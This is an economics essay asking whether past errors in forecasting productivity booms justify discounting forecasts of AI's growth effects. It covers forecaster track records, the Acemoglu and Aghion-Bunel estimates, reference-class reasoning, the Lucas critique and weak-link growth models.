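# Arguments that historical forecasting errors are a poor guide to AI's economic impact

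## Past forecasts of technology booms and the case for discounting AI forecasts

Economists' published estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth over roughly the next decade range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to total growth of 15 percent a year or more. Many economists distrust the high estimates, since earlier forecasts of technology-driven booms were often wrong, mostly because the boom came later or was smaller than expected. The discount argument is that it therefore seems prudent to mark down the new forecasts too. Its strength depends on what the earlier errors were and how closely AI resembles the technologies that forecasters misjudged.

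### Productivity and the spread of technology

Most of these forecasts concern productivity. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers get more equipment or find better ways to produce with the equipment they have. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) measures only the second kind of gain, the output growth left over after accounting for growth in labor and capital. Firms usually have to buy equipment to use a new technology, so forecasts of labor productivity growth tend to be higher than forecasts of TFP growth. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. People who mix up the two measures can easily draw the wrong conclusions when comparing forecasts.

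Small differences in productivity growth rates matter because they compound. Output per hour doubles in about 47 years at 1.5 percent annual growth and in about 23 years at 3 percent. The United States has had long periods near both rates since 1974.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. It raises productivity only through diffusion, the spread from first availability to routine, intensive use, which can take decades. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) retell the case of electricity. Factories in the early twentieth century still had the layout of water-powered mills, in which one central shaft drove all the machines and forced owners to place similar machines side by side. In the 1910s, wiring and small electric motors freed each machine from the shaft. Owners could then rearrange the floor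 and build assembly lines, and the productivity gains came about thirty years after the invention. A forecaster who expected those gains within ten years would have been right that electricity would raise productivity but about twenty years too early.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Several organizations have published long-range productivity forecasts for decades, and economists have since compared them with what happened. Since 1992, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has asked participants in its Survey of Professional Forecasters to predict average productivity growth over "the current and next nine years" (*Data Files*). Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares the median predictions with the growth that followed. For earlier decades, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects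 the estimates published at the time by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which serves Congress. CBO has also reviewed its own forecasting record, and CBO (2023) describes three shifts in the productivity trend that caused errors in its forecasts and those of others.

| Forecast | Predicted growth, % a year | Actual growth, % a year | Error | Source |
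|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1970 | 2.8 | about 1.5 from 1974 to the mid-1990s | too high | Edge and colleagues; CBO |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 1992–98 | 1.5 | 2.1–2.7 over the following decade | too low | Kishor |
| CBO, 1997 | 1.2 | more than 3 for nearly a decade | too low | Edge and colleagues; CBO |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 2004 | 2.5 | 1.3 over the following decade | too high | Kishor |

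The comparison in the first row is slightly inexact, because the Council's figure covers the whole economy and the outcome covers nonfarm business. Still, the errors are large relative to the growth rates, and they include both overestimates and underestimates. Forecasts were too high when productivity slowed in the 1970s, too low when it sped up in the late 1990s, and too high again when it slowed after about 2005.

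What the misses have in common is lateness. Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the forecasts of both the 1970s and the 1990s. Each year the forecaster takes last year's estimate of the trend and moves it a fraction of the way toward the newest growth figure:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

Their benchmark value for λ is 0.115. If the true trend jumps from 1.5 to 3 percent and the data show it cleanly, a forecaster who follows the rule will have raised their estimate to only about 2.2 percent after five years. Such caution is reasonable because productivity growth typically swings from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in the 1970s and 1990s, so one strong year is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

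The data available to forecasters can also mislead. Kishor notes that in February 1997, official statistics put productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7 percent a year, and the first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent. The survey's forecast of 1.5 percent looked optimistic against those figures, but statisticians later revised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent.

Forecasts of total output growth, which also depend on employment and recessions, show little overall bias in the United States. CBO's five-year forecasts from 1979 to 2018 were too high by 0.2 percentage points on average. Their root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, was 1.1 points. Errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in the average, at least for the two-year forecasts. CBO and the Federal Reserve both tended to predict too little output growth in the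 1980s and 1990s and too much after 2000.

Other forecasts have erred more clearly toward optimism. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), acknowledges in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) that its successive forecasts of trend productivity were too high. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* reports that in March 2025 the OBR still assumed productivity growth would rise to about 1.25 percent a year, roughly halfway between the 2.2 percent of the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and the 0.5 percent of the decade after it. That November, the OBR cut its trend forecast to 0.7 percent for 2026, rising to 1.0 percent in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Consensus Economics' *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* compares global growth in each year from 2008 to 2018 with forecasts made a decade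 earlier. The forecasts were too high in every year but 2010.

It is unclear how much of this applies to technology. The OBR's forecasters were optimistic about a return to normal after a financial crisis, not about an invention. The global forecasts also ran into a financial crisis, a debt crisis in the euro area and a fall in commodity prices. CBO traces only one large error in the US series to a burst of new technology. In the late 1990s, information technology and heavy investment in it raised productivity, and the forecasts were too low.

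### The discount argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier forecasts of technology-driven booms erred in a known direction: they put the gains too high or too early.
2. Forecasters produce AI forecasts in similar ways, from similar kinds of evidence.
3. No difference between AI and earlier technologies breaks the comparison.
4. Therefore we should scale AI growth forecasts down.

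This argument generalizes from past cases, so how much to discount AI forecasts should depend on how well each premise holds.

The record supports the first premise only in part. Electricity's gains did come late. Aghion and Bunel point out that people also expected the digital revolution to speed up growth, but growth in developed countries has fallen sharply since the early 2000s. However, the Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't provide a consistent correction factor. Correcting for the error in its 2004 forecast would mean cutting predictions roughly in half, while correcting for the errors in its 1992–98 forecasts would mean raising them by 40 to 80 percent.

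A defender of the argument can answer that official forecasters never predicted a boom in the 1990s, and that the errors that count are those of enthusiasts, such as the people who proclaimed a "new economy". That reply seems fair, but it gives up the long published series of official forecasts and bases the premise on a handful of episodes, which people may have chosen because they ended badly.

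The second premise fits some AI forecasts very well. One of Aghion and Bunel's two methods assumes that AI will do what earlier technologies did. Labor productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–32, as electricity spread, a gain of 1.3 points. In the United States it rose from 1.4 percent in 1984–95 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as computers and the internet spread, a gain of 0.8 points. They therefore estimate that AI will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. The method models AI on the best stretch of each earlier wave and bases the date of the payoff on a thirty-year lag in a single case, so there is some basis for worrying that the estimate is too optimistic.

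The premise applies less well to forecasts that AI will break from the trend. The errors that Edge and colleagues documented came from people who extrapolated past productivity data and adjusted slowly. Someone who predicts a sharp acceleration based on what AI systems can do may be badly wrong, but for a different reason. If the acceleration is real, slow adjustment would make the official forecasts too low, as in the 1990s. The recent pattern in the survey looks similar, with the ten-year forecast falling to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first round after the release of ChatGPT, and rising to 1.8 percent by early 2026.

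The best evidence for the third premise is the long stability of American growth. The economist Charles Jones makes this case in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), which the blog Conversable Economist quotes. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. That period includes the arrival of electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and Jones notes that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Some of those inventions also automated part of the work of research. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

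Conversable Economist also offers another reading of the same chart, that it may have taken that whole run of inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, AI might be the next technology to sustain that rate, and growth would slow without it. Either way, no past general-purpose technology has permanently raised the American growth rate, and anyone who expects AI to do so has to explain what is different about it.

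### One formula, two answers

Two estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ tenfold, which shows how much a forecast depends on its inputs, quite apart from history. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from Hulten's theorem. As he explains in a Project Syndicate column, the effect on total factor productivity (TFP) is the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving. If AI cuts costs by 10 percent in tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, TFP rises by 0.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel use the same approach for their second method, but with different numbers. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two sets of inputs side by side.

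| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The last two rows come from multiplying the inputs: 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 is about 0.0066, and 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 is about 0.068. No single input differs by more than a factor of three, but the second result is about ten times the first because all of Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher and the differences multiply.

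The largest difference arises partly because the studies define exposure differently. The figure near 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted a job as exposed if language models could greatly shorten some of its tasks. The 60 percent comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who used a much broader measure based on the abilities that jobs require.

Both estimates rely on Svanberg and colleagues (2024) for the share of tasks in which AI is worth adopting. That study found computer vision worth adopting in 23 percent of the relevant tasks at current costs. Acemoglu uses that figure. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes costs will not fall for ten years. They assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about half. Their treatment of costs seems sounder, but their decision to combine the wide measure of exposure with savings measured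 in a few narrow jobs is harder to defend. The 40 percent saving is an average from experiments with programmers, professional writers and customer service staff, and the extra tasks included in the wide measure may well benefit less.

Aghion and Bunel give a wide range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, based on the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. They leave out any effect of AI on the discovery of new ideas, which would raise the figure, and the dominance of a few large firms in data and computing power, which could lower it.

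Acemoglu bases his low figure on task-level evidence, not on the discount argument, and his inputs already exclude more than three quarters of the tasks AI could affect. A reader who lowered the estimate further because past forecasters were too optimistic would probably be counting the same caution twice.

### How far apart current forecasts are

Official forecasters expect growth close to that of the recent past. CBO (2026) projects that the economy's potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. It lists the adoption of generative AI among the forces behind its forecast of 1.8 percent growth in 2027 and 2028. Filippucci, Gal and Schief have since raised the academic estimate in their OECD study. Their *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) projects up to 0.9 percentage points of extra TFP growth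 a year for the United States. In 2023, the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5 percentage points of labor productivity growth a year.

AI developers describe much larger effects. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in a policy document that AI could bring growth on a scale the modern world has not seen. Its research arm published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which works through three cases to 2030. GDP ends up 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI in the modest case and 8.3 percent higher in the substantial one. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call these scenarios rather than predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so the 15 percent is best read as what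 would follow if AI advanced and spread very fast.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that forecasts of added growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year. It also describes Acemoglu and Korinek as 25-fold apart, but that compares Acemoglu's gain over ten years with Korinek's growth in one year, which reached 18 percent in one of his earlier scenarios. On a yearly basis, the gap is more than two hundredfold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress.

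The forecasts are so far apart that discounting the high ones still leaves them well above the low ones. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about 1.2 times its starting size after a decade, and one that grows by 15 percent is about four times. If the 15 percent is halved, the largest correction the survey's 2004 miss would justify, the economy still doubles. Getting from the developers' numbers to CBO's requires a reason to reject the high forecasts altogether, and that reason would have to come from the third premise.

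Critics of the discount argument raise four objections to that premise. They argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, while AI could replace human thinking across the whole economy. AI could also automate invention and so help produce its own successors. Critics add that AI spreads through computers, phones and networks people already own, so its adoption need not take decades as electricity's did. Finally, AI could change the growth rate itself, and 150 years of steady growth give forecasters no way to calibrate for such a change.

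## When past errors say something about a new technology

All four objections rest on the claim that AI belongs in a different class from the technologies forecasters misjudged. This claim matters only if errors in forecasting one technology carry over to another. In the 1970s, psychologists who studied forecasting worked out when to expect such errors to carry over.

### Inside and outside views

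In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of evidence. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales knows something about its plot and author, and also how other novels have sold. Reasoning from the details of the case became known as the inside view, and reasoning from the outcomes of similar cases as the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) blamed the inside view for overoptimism because it ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

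Plans are too optimistic because they depend on many things all going right. A building goes up on time only if no delivery comes late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be large. If a plan depends on ten independent conditions and each holds 95 percent of the time, everything goes right only 60 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky called this optimism the planning fallacy, and noted that it often appears even when people are penalized for underestimating. Someone who estimates from how long similar projects usually take doesn't have to think of every possible delay.

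Kahneman had made the mistake himself while on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel in 1976. According to an extract in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, about a year into the work he asked each member to write down how many months it would take. A colleague named Seymour compared the team with others and made a grim forecast that proved highly accurate. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that this accuracy was a fluke. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, if the forecaster has chosen the right group of past cases.

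Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two kinds of evidence:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. It is 0 if predictions have been worthless and 1 if they have been perfect. If ρ is 0.6, an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category that averages 4,000 should lower the prediction to 8,800.

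This is probably the most careful form of the discount argument, but it can also raise forecasts. In Aghion and Bunel's figures, annual growth rose by 0.8 percentage points as computers and the internet spread, far more than the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu estimates for AI. The two numbers measure different kinds of productivity, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Anyone who moves AI forecasts toward the average of past technologies should therefore raise Acemoglu's figure as well as cut the developers'. The formula also needs a value for ρ, and there have been too few general-purpose technologies to estimate one.

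Kahneman and Tversky accept that corrected forecasts will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They argue that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labeling many ordinary ones as exceptional. That seems right for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less convincing for a government that faces a single AI transition and might lose far more by missing a real boom than by preparing for one that never comes.

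### Choosing the comparison

The formula also requires a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. For a novel, this could be the author's other books, books on the same topic or all hardcover novels. A broad class provides more data, but from books that may have little in common with this one, while a narrow class is more relevant but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. Any case belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data alone can't settle which rate applies. Philosophers of probability, including Hans Reichenbach and Alan Hájek, call this the reference class problem.

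Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts had almost no useful reference class of similar past cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia.

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, ran into this problem in 2008, when they debated on a blog how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Hanson took the outside view, grouping AI with earlier jumps in the growth rate, such as those from farming and industry. He projected that after the next jump the economy would take between a week and a month to double. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. His forecast was far more dramatic than anything in the productivity literature, so an outside view need not be cautious.

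Yudkowsky (2008) answered in *The Weak Inside View* that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate a moon rocket's path before launch because they can predict each part precisely. When people repeat similar projects and are consistently too optimistic, past results predict the outcome better than detailed plans do. But when the underlying causes change, he argued, both methods fail, and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and draw loose conclusions. His example was Moore's Law, the steady increase in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so its past pace is a poor guide to what would happen if minds a million times faster took over the engineering. He was confident that progress would speed up but declined to say by how much.

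Hanson objected to the contrast itself. He wrote in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that everyone who compares two things ignores some of their features, and that which features matter depends on the purpose. For example, weight and volume matter when judging how hard a hammer is to carry, while texture and color matter when judging it as wall art. He preferred the concepts of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own. Yudkowsky replied that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together already assumed most of the conclusion.

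He later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, lists three classes that people had proposed for advanced AI:

| Reference class | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much will happen, since such beliefs have supposedly always failed |
| Farming and industry | The whole economy will speed up sharply |
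| The origin of life and of human design | Anyone who predicts continuity will look far too conservative |

Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that the right reference class was obvious. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a student who predicts finishing an essay eight days early. If the student finished each of the last three essays a day or two before the deadline, that is very good evidence about when the new one will be done, because it is the same kind of task. Hanson objected that he had never treated his projection as final, and described the two views as ends of a continuum.

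Yudkowsky seems right that the choice of reference class largely determines the conclusion of such arguments. But his alternative is of limited use to an economist because it gives the direction of a change but not its size. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, scored the incidental predictions both men made during their debate and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better. This is mild evidence for Hanson's method, though the predictions concerned developments before superintelligence and so don't test what either man expected to follow it.

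Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about how to read the history of technology than about technical facts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but holds that the succession of technologies as a whole keeps accelerating. Whether a forecaster expects a plateau or faster growth therefore depends on whether they compare AI with single inventions or with the whole succession. Extrapolating from a long trend can also fail, as when the historian Henry Adams used coal output to predict that progress would go nearly vertical by 2025.

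### When the economy itself changes

A forecaster can choose a sensible reference class and still go wrong if the economic relationships behind the estimates change. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, starts from the old observation that wages and prices rise faster in booms than in slumps. Permanent inflation would not produce a permanent boom, because the old pattern depended on what workers and firms expected. Once they expect high inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the boom disappears.

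According to the Lucas critique, the equations in an economic model summarize how people behaved under the old conditions. When conditions change, people behave differently and the equations change too. Lucas was writing about government policy, but the reasoning also applies to technology. The thirty-year delay in electricity's gains partly reflects when factory owners decided it was worth tearing up a working mill. Owners with different costs would have decided differently, so there is no reason to treat thirty years as a fixed delay. How much any such number changes has to be measured, and in some cases it may change very little.

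Changes of this kind are structural breaks, and their effect on forecasts depends on what breaks. Suppose a forecaster models growth as

growth = μ + effects of other factors + random error

where μ is average growth and the other effects average out to zero. If μ shifts to a new value μ*, the forecasts will be off by μ* − μ on average, and in the same direction year after year, until the forecaster notices. If the other effects change while μ stays put, the forecasts become less precise but not biased. The OBR's long run of overestimates looks like the result of a shift in μ.

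Forecasters can guard against such shifts by giving recent data more weight. In the updating rule that Edge and colleagues describe, raising λ from 0.115 to 0.5 would let the estimate capture 97 percent of a jump in the trend within five years, but the estimate would also absorb half of every random swing.

Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that structural breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. Critics of the discount argument therefore need to show that AI will shift average growth, and in which direction, not just that it will alter how the economy works.

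The Lucas critique also weakens some optimists' arguments. Someone who argues that the old relations no longer hold can't keep Aghion and Bunel's estimate, which is based on past technologies, while dismissing the delays that came with those technologies.

Low estimates have a similar weakness if they rely on what AI can do today. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, argues that Acemoglu's figure is reasonable for better language models but not for the systems likely to exist in ten years, which will do tasks that current ones cannot. Erdil gives earlier examples of this mistake. Frey and Osborne assumed in 2013 that computers would do best on tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. A 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics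 and image generation.

Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which shows that a system with modest computing needs can do all of this work. He assumes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's would take more computation than people have already spent on the search, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, but no more than 10^45, a limit set by evolution. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in the computation spent by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a roughly 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10 percent in case the model is wrong, but he thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above that, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

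The 10 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption of equal likelihood, and it is the chance of a capability, not a growth rate. Erdil's case against extrapolation is partly an outside view. He distrusts forecasts based on current AI because earlier forecasts of that type failed, so he too relies on a record of errors, though a different one.

### The technology's delays and the forecaster's mistakes

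Past errors are more relevant to a new technology when they came from the people making the forecasts than when they came from the earlier technologies. If a boom disappointed because the invention spread slowly or had few profitable uses, a different invention may do better. But forecasters who tend to be too optimistic about timing will tend to make the same mistake about a new technology.

Kahneman and Tversky came close to this distinction in their advice on choosing a reference class. Development projects in different technologies, such as an aircraft and a drug, are hard to compare by total cost. They are easier to compare by percentage over budget, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were, and planners in different fields have similar weaknesses. By the same logic, the size of electricity's gains may be a poor guide to the size of AI's, but the errors in predictions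 about electricity could still be informative.

| Cause of a past error | Where it came from | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms had to rebuild before the technology paid | Technology | Only if AI requires similar rebuilding |
| The technology had few profitable uses | Technology | Only if AI's uses prove as narrow |
| The forecaster gained from a high number | Forecaster | Yes, if the incentive is still there |
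| The forecaster left out complements, such as new equipment and skills | Forecaster | Yes, unless the new forecast counts them |
| The forecaster assumed that everything would go to plan | Forecaster | Yes |
| The forecaster adjusted too slowly to new data | Forecaster | Yes, but it makes forecasts too low in an acceleration |

A past forecasting error often reflects both the technology and a mistake by the forecaster. The delay while factories were rearranged for electricity was due to the technology, but a forecaster who failed to allow for it also made a mistake. AI might avoid that delay, but today's forecasters may still have missed others, which could come from regulation, poor data or customers who want to deal with a person.

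One way to separate forecasters' optimism from a technology's failure to meet expectations is to look at forecasts that had nothing to do with a new technology. The OBR's overestimates after the financial crisis, for example, were not caused by a disappointing invention, so at least part of the optimism came from its forecasters or their methods. Students, writers and engineers who underestimate how long their work will take show the same tendency on a smaller scale.

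Still, how much to discount a forecast should depend on who made it. The planning fallacy is best documented among people who forecast their own projects. AI companies that predict the effects of their own products are in much the same position, unlike academic economists who estimate cost savings from outside the industry. The companies also benefit when investors expect a boom. The main documented fault of official forecasters is that they are slow to adjust their forecasts, which calls for a different correction.

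### What is left without the record

If the critics are right that past technologies tell us little about AI, the original forecasts should be widened to allow more room for outcomes both below and above those of past technologies. Those forecasts were already uncertain, and dropping the historical comparison removes information without making them more accurate.

Experts also tend to make their ranges too narrow. A range that people are 98 percent sure contains the true answer should miss it about 2 percent of the time, but in the studies Kahneman and Tversky review, such ranges typically missed more than 25 percent of the time. One cause is that experts assume normal conditions without saying so, and say that "all bets are off" if those conditions change. Weather forecasters do much better because they see similar situations repeatedly and learn the results the next day. Nobody has had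 that kind of practice forecasting the effects of general-purpose technologies.

Even a forecaster who keeps the reference class should narrow the range only a little. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If ρ is 0.4, the range for the case is 92 percent as wide.

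In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that AI will add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. A reader thinks AI will probably resemble past technologies, which here would mean 0.6 points, but gives some weight to three other outcomes.

| Outcome (invented) | Chance | Extra growth, points a year | Chance × growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does less than past technologies | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
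| AI resembles past technologies | 70% | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| The forecast is right | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| AI changes the growth rate itself | 10% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Mean | | | 1.59 |

The median is 0.6. The mean is 1.59, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the one outcome in ten where growth takes off. The mean is close to the original 1.5 only by coincidence. The reader still thinks the forecast has only a 10 percent chance of being right, and that growth has an 80 percent chance of falling short of it.

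The best single number to report depends on how it will be used. Reporting the median, 0.6, would be off by 1.07 points on average, while reporting the mean, 1.59, would be off by 1.68. The mean is better if large misses do disproportionate harm, because it minimizes the average squared error. A shop deciding how much stock to order next year can probably use the median, but the median would serve a finance ministry badly in deciding whether to prepare for mass changes in employment.

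The mean of the growth rates also understates the average effect on the size of the economy, because growth compounds. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, its average size after ten years across the four outcomes is 1.48 times its starting size. A steady 1.59 points of extra growth would bring it to only 1.42 times. Matching the average size would take about 2 points of extra growth.

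Forecasters who report the median tend to have better records. In this example, a forecast of 0.6 would be exactly right seven times in ten, while 1.59 never would be. A forecaster could therefore earn an excellent record over many such cases without saying anything useful about the unlikely outcomes.

The mean also has a problem, because it is easy to inflate. Moving one percentage point of probability from the 0.6 outcome to growth of 100 points would raise the mean by about a full point, and it is hard to show from past data that 1 percent is too high. Cutting the chance of the 10-point outcome from 10 percent to 1 percent, and giving the difference to the 0.6 outcome, would lower the mean to 0.74. The median would stay at 0.6 in both cases.

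Reporting both a median of 0.6 points and a one in ten chance of 10 points would be more informative. People who disagree could then say which number they dispute. The history of earlier technologies is mostly relevant to the median. It offers little help in estimating the chance of 10 points, since no general-purpose technology has raised American growth by anything like 10 points a year. That estimate has to rest on what AI can do and how the economy would respond.

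## The argument that AI can replace human thinking across the economy

How much AI could change growth depends first on how much human work it can do. A combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers, but it can't do office or shop work, so people who lost farm jobs could move to jobs that no machine did. AI may leave fewer such jobs. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) asks what would happen if AI could perform every mental task, and AI with advanced robots every physical one. The essay also contains the best evidence for the discount argument, 150 years of steady American growth, yet Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence would speed up growth. In an earlier abstract, Jones wrote that one could certainly argue that "this time is different".

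The case for much faster growth has four premises:

1. Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks and left them the rest.
2. AI, together with robots, could do nearly all the tasks that people now do.
3. Investment could then multiply the supply of labor, because companies can build machines much faster than populations grow.
4. Scarce labor is the main thing that stops investment from producing lasting growth, so growth would speed up.

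### Labor that investment can multiply

Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula such as

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labor. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and labor. If capital doubles while labor stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, because the same people have to work with twice as many machines. These diminishing returns eventually stop growth that comes from investment alone.

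For the United States, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an investment rate of 20 percent of output, annual wear of 5 percent of capital and a starting capital stock worth 2.5 years of output. With these values, and with labor and technology fixed, capital grows by 3 percent in the first year. Growth then slows, and it stops once capital has roughly doubled and output has risen by about 26 percent, because all investment then goes to replacing worn-out capital.

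If machines can do everything that people do, the formula becomes

Y = B × K

where B is the output from each unit of capital. Doubling capital now doubles output. Investment keeps pace with wear, and the same economy grows by 3 percent a year indefinitely, without any new workers or ideas. If machines also improve, growth accelerates, since each machine produces more output to reinvest. With B rising by 4 percent a year, output would grow by about 7 percent in the first year, 11 percent after ten years and 17 percent after twenty.

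The mathematics is sound, but it requires a stronger premise than the second one. Y = BK describes an economy in which machines do every essential task, while the second premise is only that they could do nearly all of them. In many models, the difference between "nearly all" and "all" is enormous.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) raised the main objection to this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve, an idea that goes back to the economist William Baumol in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy in which people write articles and construct buildings. AI that made writing a hundred times faster might only double the size of this economy, because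 articles can't substitute for buildings.

Jones and Tonetti call these slow, essential tasks weak links. How much they hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. The model allows AI to replace a worker completely at a given task, but the other tasks still limit total output because the extra output can't replace them.

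Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, which currently account for a share s of all costs. Call the output of those tasks Yₐ and the output of the rest Yᵣ. Total output then satisfies

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = αₐ × Yₐ^((σ−1)/σ) + αᵣ × Yᵣ^((σ−1)/σ)

where αₐ and αᵣ are weights. In competitive markets, the first term on the right makes up a share s of the total and the second makes up 1 − s. When σ is below 1 the exponents are negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Yₐ goes to infinity. Only the second term remains. If Y′ is the new level of output,

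Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

and solving for the gain gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the new level of output as a multiple of the old one.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Share of costs, s | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, at half of labor income | 33.3% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.38 |
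| Half of all inputs | 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| All but a twentieth | 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make the economy just 2 percent richer. That holds when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5. At 0.3, the value he and Tonetti had adopted by then, the gain is less than 1 percent.

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of labor's two-thirds share of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent, though they print 18. Conversable Economist also reports a 19 percent gain from Jones's essay, but the match is a coincidence, because cognitive labor there makes up half of all inputs and the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is 0.2.

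A 19 percent gain is large by the standards of most forecasts, though tiny next to infinite productivity. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice Aghion and Bunel's main estimate of 0.68 points. Over thirty years, it would add about 0.6 points a year.

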